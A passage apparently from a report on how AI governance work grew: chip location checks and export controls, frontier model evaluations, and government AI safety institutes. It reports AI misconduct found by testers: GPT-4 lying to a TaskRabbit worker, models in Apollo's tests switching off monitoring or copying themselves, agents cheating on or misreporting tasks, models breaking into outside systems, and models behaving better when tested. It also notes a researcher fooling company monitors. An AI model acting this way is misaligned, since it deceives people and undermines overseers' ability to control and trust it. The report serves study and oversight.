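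Several of the enforcement ideas depend on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into or around a chip that report or limit how its owner uses it. Companies already build similar features for commercial reasons. For example, Nvidia has limited how well some of its gaming cards mine cryptocurrency so that gamers could still buy them.

The mechanism closest to use is a location check. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer. Using several servers in different places narrows down the position, so a seller can confirm that a chip licensed for Malaysia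 hasn't gone to China.

Philanthropists began to pay for this kind of engineering in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants, slightly above the planned maximum of $4 million. The money was for a more ambitious device, a secure processor in a tamper-resistant case that could enforce many rules on the chip beside it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and the investor Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. The engineering firm Amodo Design received $1.2 million, two projects at the company Earendil received $1.3 million, and university teams received about $1 million.

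In the first half of 2025, Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, offered another $2–10 million. A prototype of the location check already existed, but Longview wanted a version that worked across whole data centres, was accurate to within 100–500 kilometres and resisted sophisticated attempts to fool it. It also considered giving $2–10 million in seed money to a new organisation to build the secure processor within two or three years. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* has since closed to applicants.

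These devices are meant for an owner who would cheat only in secret, and who may give up if the attempt is expensive or likely to leave traces. Longview did not expect them to stop every opponent, because a hostile state that doesn't mind getting caught will break them. An ordinary company will mostly obey the rules without them.

### The November 2026 rule and the bills in Congress

Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how BIS restricted this on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. Data centres that already provide this computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence.

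"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. BIS counts linked data centres together, so a provider can't stay under the threshold by splitting a large customer's work between buildings. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sent there might end up in China. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt. The same document finally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

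Congress may go further. By July 2026, legislators had moved to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, a step that Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called a new escalation in the technology rivalry. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the bills needed to join the package. None of the bills was law at that point.

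- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and from Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

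### Prepared ideas or rivalry with China

One account of this history is that researchers worked out ideas early and governments adopted them when the need arose. The other is that rivalry with China would have led to the controls even if no one in AI governance had written about chips.

The second account better explains the export controls themselves. Heim summarised the government's stated reasons in 2022 as China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, its use of AI in human rights abuses against the Uyghurs, and military applications. Even before the controls, ASML needed a Dutch export licence to send its most advanced machines to China, and the Dutch government had never got round to approving one. The policy also drew Heim's attention to China. He told Wiblin that he had not thought much about the country before, and that people brought him the subject because it involved chips.

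But people who had studied chips were working in the White House. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, and Tarun Chhabra, one of its senior fellows, took posts there on technology and national security in 2021. Khan joined the staff of the National Security Council. Restricting the chips and the machines together also fits CSET's analysis of the supply chain. This doesn't prove that these people changed the controls, but they were hired for their expertise and probably influenced the details.

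Heim used to say that compute governance was "happening without a lot of knowledge", which seems to count against a large role for researchers, but he added that governments were bringing in experts by June 2023. The remark fits the October 2022 rule's definition of an AI chip, which Nvidia got around, better than its restrictions on manufacturing equipment. Heim was fairly confident in those restrictions, and CSET had done some of its most detailed work on the subject. BIS changed the chip definition four months after Heim criticised it in public, but Nvidia's modified chips were public knowledge, so the timing is weak evidence that he influenced the change.

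Rivalry with China doesn't explain the training thresholds well. Making a company in California report its largest training run to Washington does not slow a company in Beijing, and the European Union had no comparable contest with China. Whittlestone and colleagues asked for reports on very large training runs about seven months before the executive order required them. They could already quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that governments should have insight into such runs, so it is hard to say whose advice counted. But the idea clearly came from people thinking about frontier AI, not from trade officials.

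The location check is the closest match between a research proposal and an official text. According to Longview, US export rules suggested that data centres could demonstrate compliance by showing "ping times to nearby secure servers", which is the method described above. Longview also noted that the rules required limits on how quickly model weights could leave certain data centres, another subject of technical research. Both provisions are consistent with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government dropped within months. The location check has since returned as one option in the Chip Security Act.

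The reversals help distinguish between the two accounts. The American reporting requirement, which rested on concern about frontier AI, ended when the presidency changed hands. The controls on China survived that change, though with the exception for the H200, which suggests that rivalry gave them broader support than researchers alone could have provided.

The effect of rivalry on policy also varied. Faisal reports that in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to keep an earlier chip bill out of the defence package. The politics then changed, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the November 2026 rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Huang later told senators he believed people were smuggling computers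 with Nvidia chips into China. BIS (2026) stated that its rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which puts its origin well outside the AI governance field. Even so, Heim had called cloud computing "another choke point" more than three years earlier.

Rivalry probably led to the export controls and kept them in place, while researchers influenced some of their details and had more influence on the thresholds. If so, counting the people worried about catastrophe was the wrong way to judge in 2021 whether compute governance was neglected, because most of the people who later entered the field cared about chips for a different reason.

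### What stayed thin

Policy analysis grew faster than engineering. In 2023, 80,000 Hours observed that some aspects of AI hardware had no experts among people working to reduce existential risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms have "low technological readiness", with no functional prototypes. It describes software-based location checks as feasible in the near term, and highly tamper-resistant hardware versions as needing more research. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations and measures its power use, so part of the groundwork exists.

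Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compared ten ways to check where chips are, who has them and what they are for. They rated the location check as highly effective and not invasive, but "novel", meaning nobody currently uses it to enforce export controls. The established methods are on-site inspections and buyer identity checks. Inspectors can be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, alleging that dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers stood in for machines that had already left.

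An owner can defeat the location check by extracting the chip's secret key, putting it in a decoy near the server, and shipping the real chip elsewhere. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying each chip by the physical quirks of its hardware instead, which are harder to transfer. They presented the work at the second workshop on technical AI governance at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The field now has a regular place to publish, but researchers are still working on a basic flaw in its most mature mechanism.

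Funding is shorter in some parts of compute governance than in others. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, about 110 times the flexHEG grants of 2024, although BIS would also have to use that money to police many other exports. Avellar and Grunewald think BIS would still have less than it needs, so they prefer methods that exporters or independent auditors can carry out. BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors.

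The Chip Security Act could bring either far more engineers or hardly any into compute governance. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal background, points out that the definition also covers periodic audits at the buyer's site. If the department requires only audits, the law will create work for inspectors but little demand for secure hardware.

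Nvidia may fill part of the gap. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. A chip designer can deploy such a system far faster than a small grantee because it controls the product and the terms of sale. But it also earns money from the chips it would be tracking, so independent engineers are still needed to test whether the system can be fooled.

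## Frontier model evaluations

Testers evaluate a model for a feared harm by choosing a task that resembles part of that harm, scoring the model on it and comparing the score with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, delays the release or cancels it.

Suppose a developer worries that its model could help people without scientific training make a dangerous virus. Testing this directly would be reckless, so the testers ask 40 novices to write plans for growing a harmless virus that needs similar laboratory steps. Twenty can use the model, and the other 20 can use only a search engine. Experts judge that 9 of the 20 plans written with the model would work, compared with 2 of the 20 written without it, so the model raised the success rate from 10 to 45 percent. Before the test, the developer had decided to add a filter blocking questions about dangerous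 biology if a model more than doubled the rate, so it installs the filter before release.

A low score is harder to interpret. If each group had produced two working plans, the model might be useless to novices, the novices might have questioned it badly, or the model might have detected the test and underperformed. With 20 people in each group, chance could also hide a moderate effect. A low score is reassuring only to the extent that testers tried to draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation.

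### The first testers

Developers tested their own models in 2021 and 2022, but mostly for everyday harms. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published 38,961 attempts by paid workers to get harmful answers out of chat models. The answers ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical advice. Few people outside the companies were testing whether a model could help build a weapon or escape its developer's control. McAleese's technical table in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists three organisations under "Evals" and dates all three to 2023.

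METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), one of the three, is slightly older than that. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to start it, according to a Business Insider story relayed by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). The team first worked as ARC Evals, part of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in 2023.

The best-known early project of the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team was a test of GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) explains that the testers wanted to know whether the model could make money, copy itself to new servers and protect itself from being shut down. They connected it to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. In one exercise, the model asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit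 to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

ARC Evals found that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources. But it had not received the final version and could not train the model further on the task, which might have revealed more ability. OpenAI had also not published a rule for what it would do if the model succeeded at the task.

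Two months later, Toby Shevlane and 20 co-authors set out how such tests could guide decisions, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They distinguished tests of dangerous capabilities, which measure what a model can do, from tests of alignment, which measure what it tends to do. The first kind would flag a model that can write working malware, even if it always refused to write any. Their list of dangerous capabilities included cyberattacks, manipulation, acquiring weapons and self-replication. They wanted the results to influence whether a company continued training a model or released it, how well it guarded the model against theft, and what it told the public.

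Shevlane and his co-authors also warned that tests would miss dangers nobody had thought of, and that a model might behave well only while being tested. They worked at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities and policy institutes. Three of them, Markus Anderljung, Shahar Avin and Yoshua Bengio, also co-wrote the 19-author paper on compute governance in 2024.

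### Company frameworks created a steady demand for tests

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed levels of model ability and the safeguards the company would need before going beyond each one. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul the same month, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks.

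A company with such a policy needs test results for every important new model, whether or not the people producing them worry about catastrophe. It also needs someone to check its reasoning. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They rated the risk very low but not negligible, and wrote the report as practice for duties the policy might later impose. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* the same day, after Anthropic had shared redacted and unredacted drafts with it.

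The practice soon became routine. METR published at least four more reviews of Anthropic's risk documents by November 2026. The Anthropic report it reviewed that autumn covered February to July 2026 and was 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The policies that created this work have since become less strict. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The company still has reason to order tests, but a bad result no longer obliges it to stop, so each test is less valuable unless a government or the public acts on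 the result.

### Apollo, Gray Swan and later testers

Apollo Research, founded in Britain in 2023, specialises in studying whether models deceive the people in charge of them. For *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo gave six models a goal and let them come across files showing that their developers had a different one. In some tests, the files also described plans to monitor or replace the model. Five of the six models schemed in at least one test, for example by switching off the monitoring or trying to copy themselves to another server.

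Evaluation results can affect a release. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4, Apollo tested an early version of the model in 2025 and found so much deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version.

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University founded Gray Swan AI, which McAleese dates to 2024. It sells security testing and protective software to companies that build or use AI, and runs public contests with prizes for making models break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one contest in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models and succeeded more than 60,000 times.

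McAleese's 2025 table lists METR (31 FTE), Apollo (19) and Britain's AI Security Institute (50) under "Evals", a category that grew from nothing to 100 FTE in about three years. The real number of testers is probably well above 100, because McAleese gives each organisation only one category. Any testers at Anthropic are counted among its 40 FTE under "interpretability", the study of how models work internally. Gray Swan, listed outside "Evals", has 3 FTE, which leaves out everyone who takes part in its contests.

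METR has grown slowly since then. Business Insider put its staff at 35 in August 2026, according to 金融界, four more than McAleese had estimated a year earlier. Barnes said METR could raise the money to become several times larger but could not find enough suitable people, even with pay of up to $503,000 a year.

### Why the area filled so quickly

The biggest reason the area filled up was probably that companies needed the results. A developer about to release a model has to know what the model can do, partly to meet its own policy and partly to avoid a scandal. It can also provide the most important input, which is access to the model. Researchers working on chip location checks, by contrast, had to persuade a government to require their product.

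The work also suited people who already had jobs in machine learning. Someone who can connect a model to a set of software tools and measure how often it succeeds can usually write an evaluation, though a test about viruses or power grids also needs a specialist in the subject. This allowed people to switch quickly, but it also means METR recruits from the same pool as the developers, and its pay reflects this.

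A small team could start cheaply because it could rent a model over the internet and needed no laboratory or factory. METR has since made this easier by releasing Hawk, its software for running large numbers of tests, which at least one government unit uses (METR's *Progress Report* (2026)). But the most demanding work is no longer cheap. In a hostile blog post, *METR DFIR Role*, Ottenheimer (2026) points out that METR used about $400,000 in credits donated by OpenAI to investigate one incident. He adds that a thief with a stolen METR access key spent roughly $600,000 in credits over three weeks before anyone noticed, which suggests that METR's normal spending is large.

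### Tests before release and research on deployed models

The largest study of what researchers publish on these subjects suggests that they concentrate on the period before release. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, drawn from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, the study classified 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as research on safety and reliability, and sorted these into eight subjects.

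Universities contributed to 795 of the 1,178 papers and companies to 383, but other researchers cite company work far more. Strauss and colleagues split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so that a company wouldn't get full credit for a paper written mostly by outsiders. By this measure, the companies produced 30 percent of all generative AI papers but received 60 percent of the citations. Safety and reliability made up 16 percent of company papers, compared with 12 percent of university papers.

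The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on model alignment and on testing and evaluation. They became less interested in bias, which appears when people use a model to sort job applications or medical patients. Most of the testing research dealt with models before release. In the study, two language models classified only 15 to 35 percent of the testing papers as dealing substantively with models in use.

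Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers for words related to high-risk uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They found about 67 company papers (4 percent of the company total) and 217 university papers (6 percent of the university total).

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
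| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

None of the 22 papers on persuasion and similar behaviour covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots, although families had already sued Character.AI over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Only four papers in the whole collection dealt with the filters and moderation systems that companies put around their models.

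The keyword search probably missed some papers. For instance, a paper on AI advice to patients might not contain "hospital", "clinician" or "health insurance", which the study gives as examples of its medical search terms. Readers can also learn little from the results about work that companies do not publish, and Google DeepMind published much less in 2024 than in 2023.

The study has two further limits as evidence about crowding. It left out system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of new models, so it probably understates how much testing they do before release. Its testing category also includes both ordinary reliability checks and tests for dangerous abilities. The study therefore supports the view that studying models before release is a busy field, but it doesn't show that too many people test whether models can help build weapons.

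Few researchers study deployed models, partly because the subject is hard to study from outside, so another researcher may not be especially useful there. An outsider can test a released model by typing questions into it, but finding out how it affects millions of users requires conversation logs and incident reports that only the company holds. Companies have little reason to share records that might help someone sue them. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give limited samples to vetted academics and more data to accredited auditors, with legal protection for both sides. Until something like this happens, adding researchers won't make the subject easier to study.

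### Auditors by 31 December

The US government has begun to ask for outside checks, though it can't yet enforce them. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, some of which called for third-party oversight. O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology.

New commitments followed on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI safety. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of its goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

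By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. The accord is voluntary, and a company that misses the date faces no penalty (Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies also have until January to settle standards for their internal controls and arrange board reviews (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so they will hire auditors before agreeing on the standards the auditors could check.

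Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 under which auditors compare companies' conduct with the companies' promises. A Massachusetts bill, still under negotiation in November, would add independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. If it applied to all six companies in the accord, they would need 18 such evaluations a year between them.

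There may not be enough people to evaluate frontier models. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the skills that auditors need, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions and the related questions about corporate governance. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a bill that would have the government do some of the auditing until there are enough independent auditors.

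On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give six METR staff company computers, a place to work, and almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). The same arrangement at all six companies would take 36 people, one more than METR's entire staff in August. The companies could hire accounting or security firms instead, but those firms would need people who can judge whether a model is hiding an ability.

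People do test frontier models in 2026, but the area could easily still need more testers. Demand for testing has grown along with the number of people doing it, so the value of joining has fallen less than it would appear from the headcount alone. That value also depends on the job. One more person who can lead an audit inside a company probably adds a great deal, but another public test of textbook biology probably adds little, since leading models already do well on the subject.

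### Access and independence

Testers have far better access than they did in 2023. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how staff used them. METR concluded that AI agents used inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

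One METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, a test nobody could have run from outside the company. METR reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring systems with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. METR therefore thought the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat.

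METR now prefers periodic assessments of a whole company to the usual test of one model at release. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before the public sees it, and a test at release comes too late to catch what the model does in that time. But periodic assessments require continuing access, which companies have given to very few people. A newcomer who joins METR may be able to use its access, but someone who starts a new group has to earn the companies' trust first.

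Giving METR better access does not always mean that the public learns more. METR based its October review only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have exercised a veto but removed nothing. A few weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a great deal of private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

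Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR deserves less trust than an ordinary auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor.

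Ottenheimer makes a similar complaint about METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents. METR worked on OpenAI's premises with data OpenAI had assembled. It saw only 285 records, selected by OpenAI, on its first two visits and received the full set on the third. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

These objections show that METR lacks a bank supervisor's legal independence, but not that it goes easy on companies. METR (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, in which it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

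METR disagreed with Anthropic again in the autumn. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed, so the review may not have caused the change.

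An outside reviewer can also help just by asking for records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests that an outside partner had built and accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three such incidents. While gathering records to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth. More testing isn't always safer, since mistakes in the tests led to all four incidents.

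### What current methods can detect

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based evaluations of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too high for the results to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

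METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, illustrates the problem. METR times how long skilled people take to complete each task, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and h is 2 hours, the model completes about 88 percent of half-hour tasks and 12 percent of eight-hour tasks.

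Suppose the longest tasks in the test take people 16 hours. With the same β, a model with a 50-hour horizon would complete about 84 percent of them, and a model with a 200-hour horizon about 97 percent. On ten such tasks, the models would average 8.4 and 9.7 successes, so one lucky or unlucky run could hide most of a fourfold difference in ability. Adding tasks that take people several weeks would help, but testers have to write those tasks and find experts to attempt them.

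High scores can be misleading. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish or appear to finish. Some apparent successes on METR's long tasks were achieved by cheating, so testers have to read what the model did, which takes far longer than counting correct answers.

A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes tests of what a model tends to do less reliable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much if the model recognises them all.

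In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with Anthropic's best guess that the risk of catastrophe from its models' own harmful behaviour was low. The reviewers reached this view mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because the safeguards or training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. This reason for reassurance will weaken as models become more capable, and testers will need methods that can tell a safe model from one that only behaves well in tests.

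## Government AI safety institutes

METR and other private testers can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. A government could require access by law, and it can also draw on classified knowledge about weapons. No government had a team for such tests in 2021, when Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark of the newly founded Anthropic proposed a first step towards one in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They wrote that facial recognition, deepfakes and biased language systems had surprised governments, although researchers had been developing the underlying technology for more than a decade. They also wrote that governments mostly learned about AI by convening experts, which was too slow.

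The proposal distinguished measurement from monitoring. A government measures when it gathers information to reduce its uncertainty, for example by checking how often a face recognition product fails on people with dark skin. It monitors when it repeats the check to see what has changed. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do both for systems already on the market and for research that might get there within a few years. To follow research, officials would track benchmark scores, numbers of papers, the size of datasets and the computing power behind each result. Computing power could give particularly early warning, because a language model's potential for good and harm grows with the amount its developer uses.

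Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting small. Their options ranged from the cheapest, extra money for teams in existing agencies, to the most ambitious, a new government department. Their eight pilot projects included a survey of who is represented in AI datasets, competitions to find weaknesses in computer vision systems, and a record of the economic tasks for which companies used AI. None involved testing a model before its release. In a footnote, they ruled out privileged access to companies' intellectual property and expected governments to examine only what an ordinary customer could buy.

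Some of this work was already being done by 2021. In 2019 NIST, the American standards agency that later hosted the US institute, evaluated more than a hundred face recognition systems and found that many performed worse for some demographic groups. Stanford University and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, compared national AI activity. Governments therefore already had AI testers in 2021, some of them at NIST, but very few were testing for catastrophic abilities, because NIST's tests were for errors and bias.

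### Two institutes in just over six months

On 24 April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. He wrote in a progress report later that year that the responsible department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he became chair. The government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and made it permanent on 2 November as the AI Safety Institute (AISI).

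Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched AISI at an international summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Several leading developers also agreed that governments should test their next models before release, but the agreement was not legally binding.

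In London the same week, Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American institute, two days after the executive order that required companies to report very large training runs. The Commerce Department placed it inside NIST. In August 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in November it published the results of its first joint test with AISI, which examined a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

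It is hard to tell how much the 2021 proposal contributed. Whittlestone and Clark thanked Matt Clifford for discussions and feedback, and Clifford later helped Sunak prepare the summit, so at least one person close to the decision knew their ideas. But the two governments skipped the pilot projects and made access to unreleased models central to the institutes' work, though Whittlestone and Clark had said they were not proposing such access.

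AISI grew from one researcher in June 2023 to more than 100 technical staff by March 2026. Its budget was £66 million in 2025/26, and DSIT (2025) planned £60 million for each of the following four years to maintain current operations. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million without specifying a spending period. If AISI spends the money by March 2030, its four-year total will rise from £240 million to £360 million, an average of £90 million a year. The taskforce's £100 million in 2023 was start-up money, so it can't be compared directly with these annual budgets.

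Congress kept the American institute's regular funding at $10 million a year from fiscal year 2024 through 2026, according to a vendor's blog post, Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings the 2026 total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. AISI's £66 million was worth about $89 million at the October 2026 exchange rate, almost six times the American total. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that $15 million is too little for the tasks in the Trump administration's AI plan.

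| Body | Founded | Latest funding | Staff | Powers over developers | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | £60 million planned for 2026/27, before the extra £120 million | Over 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations | None of its own | By agreement with major developers |
| US centre at NIST | November 2023 | About $15 million in 2026 | Less than a third of the British total | None | By agreement with five developers |
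| European AI Office | June 2024 | Part of the European Commission's budget | Over 140, more than 40 of them in the safety unit | Can demand information, evaluate models and seek fines | Can request access under the AI Act |

The American staff figure comes from Transformer, which gives only the ratio between the American centre's staff and AISI's. If AISI has about 150 people, the number in an undated opinion article, the American centre has fewer than 50. That would still be several times McAleese's 2025 estimate of 10.

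Europe's office is the only one of the three that can enforce rules on developers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself and, since August 2026, fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AISI and the American centre can ask for access, but developers can legally refuse.

### Institutes in other countries

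Other governments followed quickly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to connect their institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

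The members' institutes differ greatly. Japan opened one in February 2024 within its existing information technology agency, and South Korea opened one that November within a state research institute. Singapore gave the title of AI safety institute to a university research centre it had set up in 2022. France announced a national institute in January 2025 but created no new legal body, asking existing agencies and laboratories to coordinate their work instead. Canada budgeted C$50 million over five years for its institute. Australia and Kenya joined the network without institutes of their own, and Australia announced one only in November 2025.

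In January 2025, India, which was not a founding member, announced an institute that would share work among universities and other partners. In February, a group of Chinese research organisations presented a joint body as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. This body also relies mainly on existing organisations.

Counting institutes overstates how many people have entered the field, because a country can join the list by renaming a research centre or appointing a coordinator, even if nobody changes jobs. Staff estimates that are out of date understate the number. For example, Longterm Wiki's *UK AI Safety Institute*, which includes a machine-written summary and was last updated in December 2025, puts AISI's technical staff at about 30, less than a third of the official figure three months later.

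### Where the staff came from

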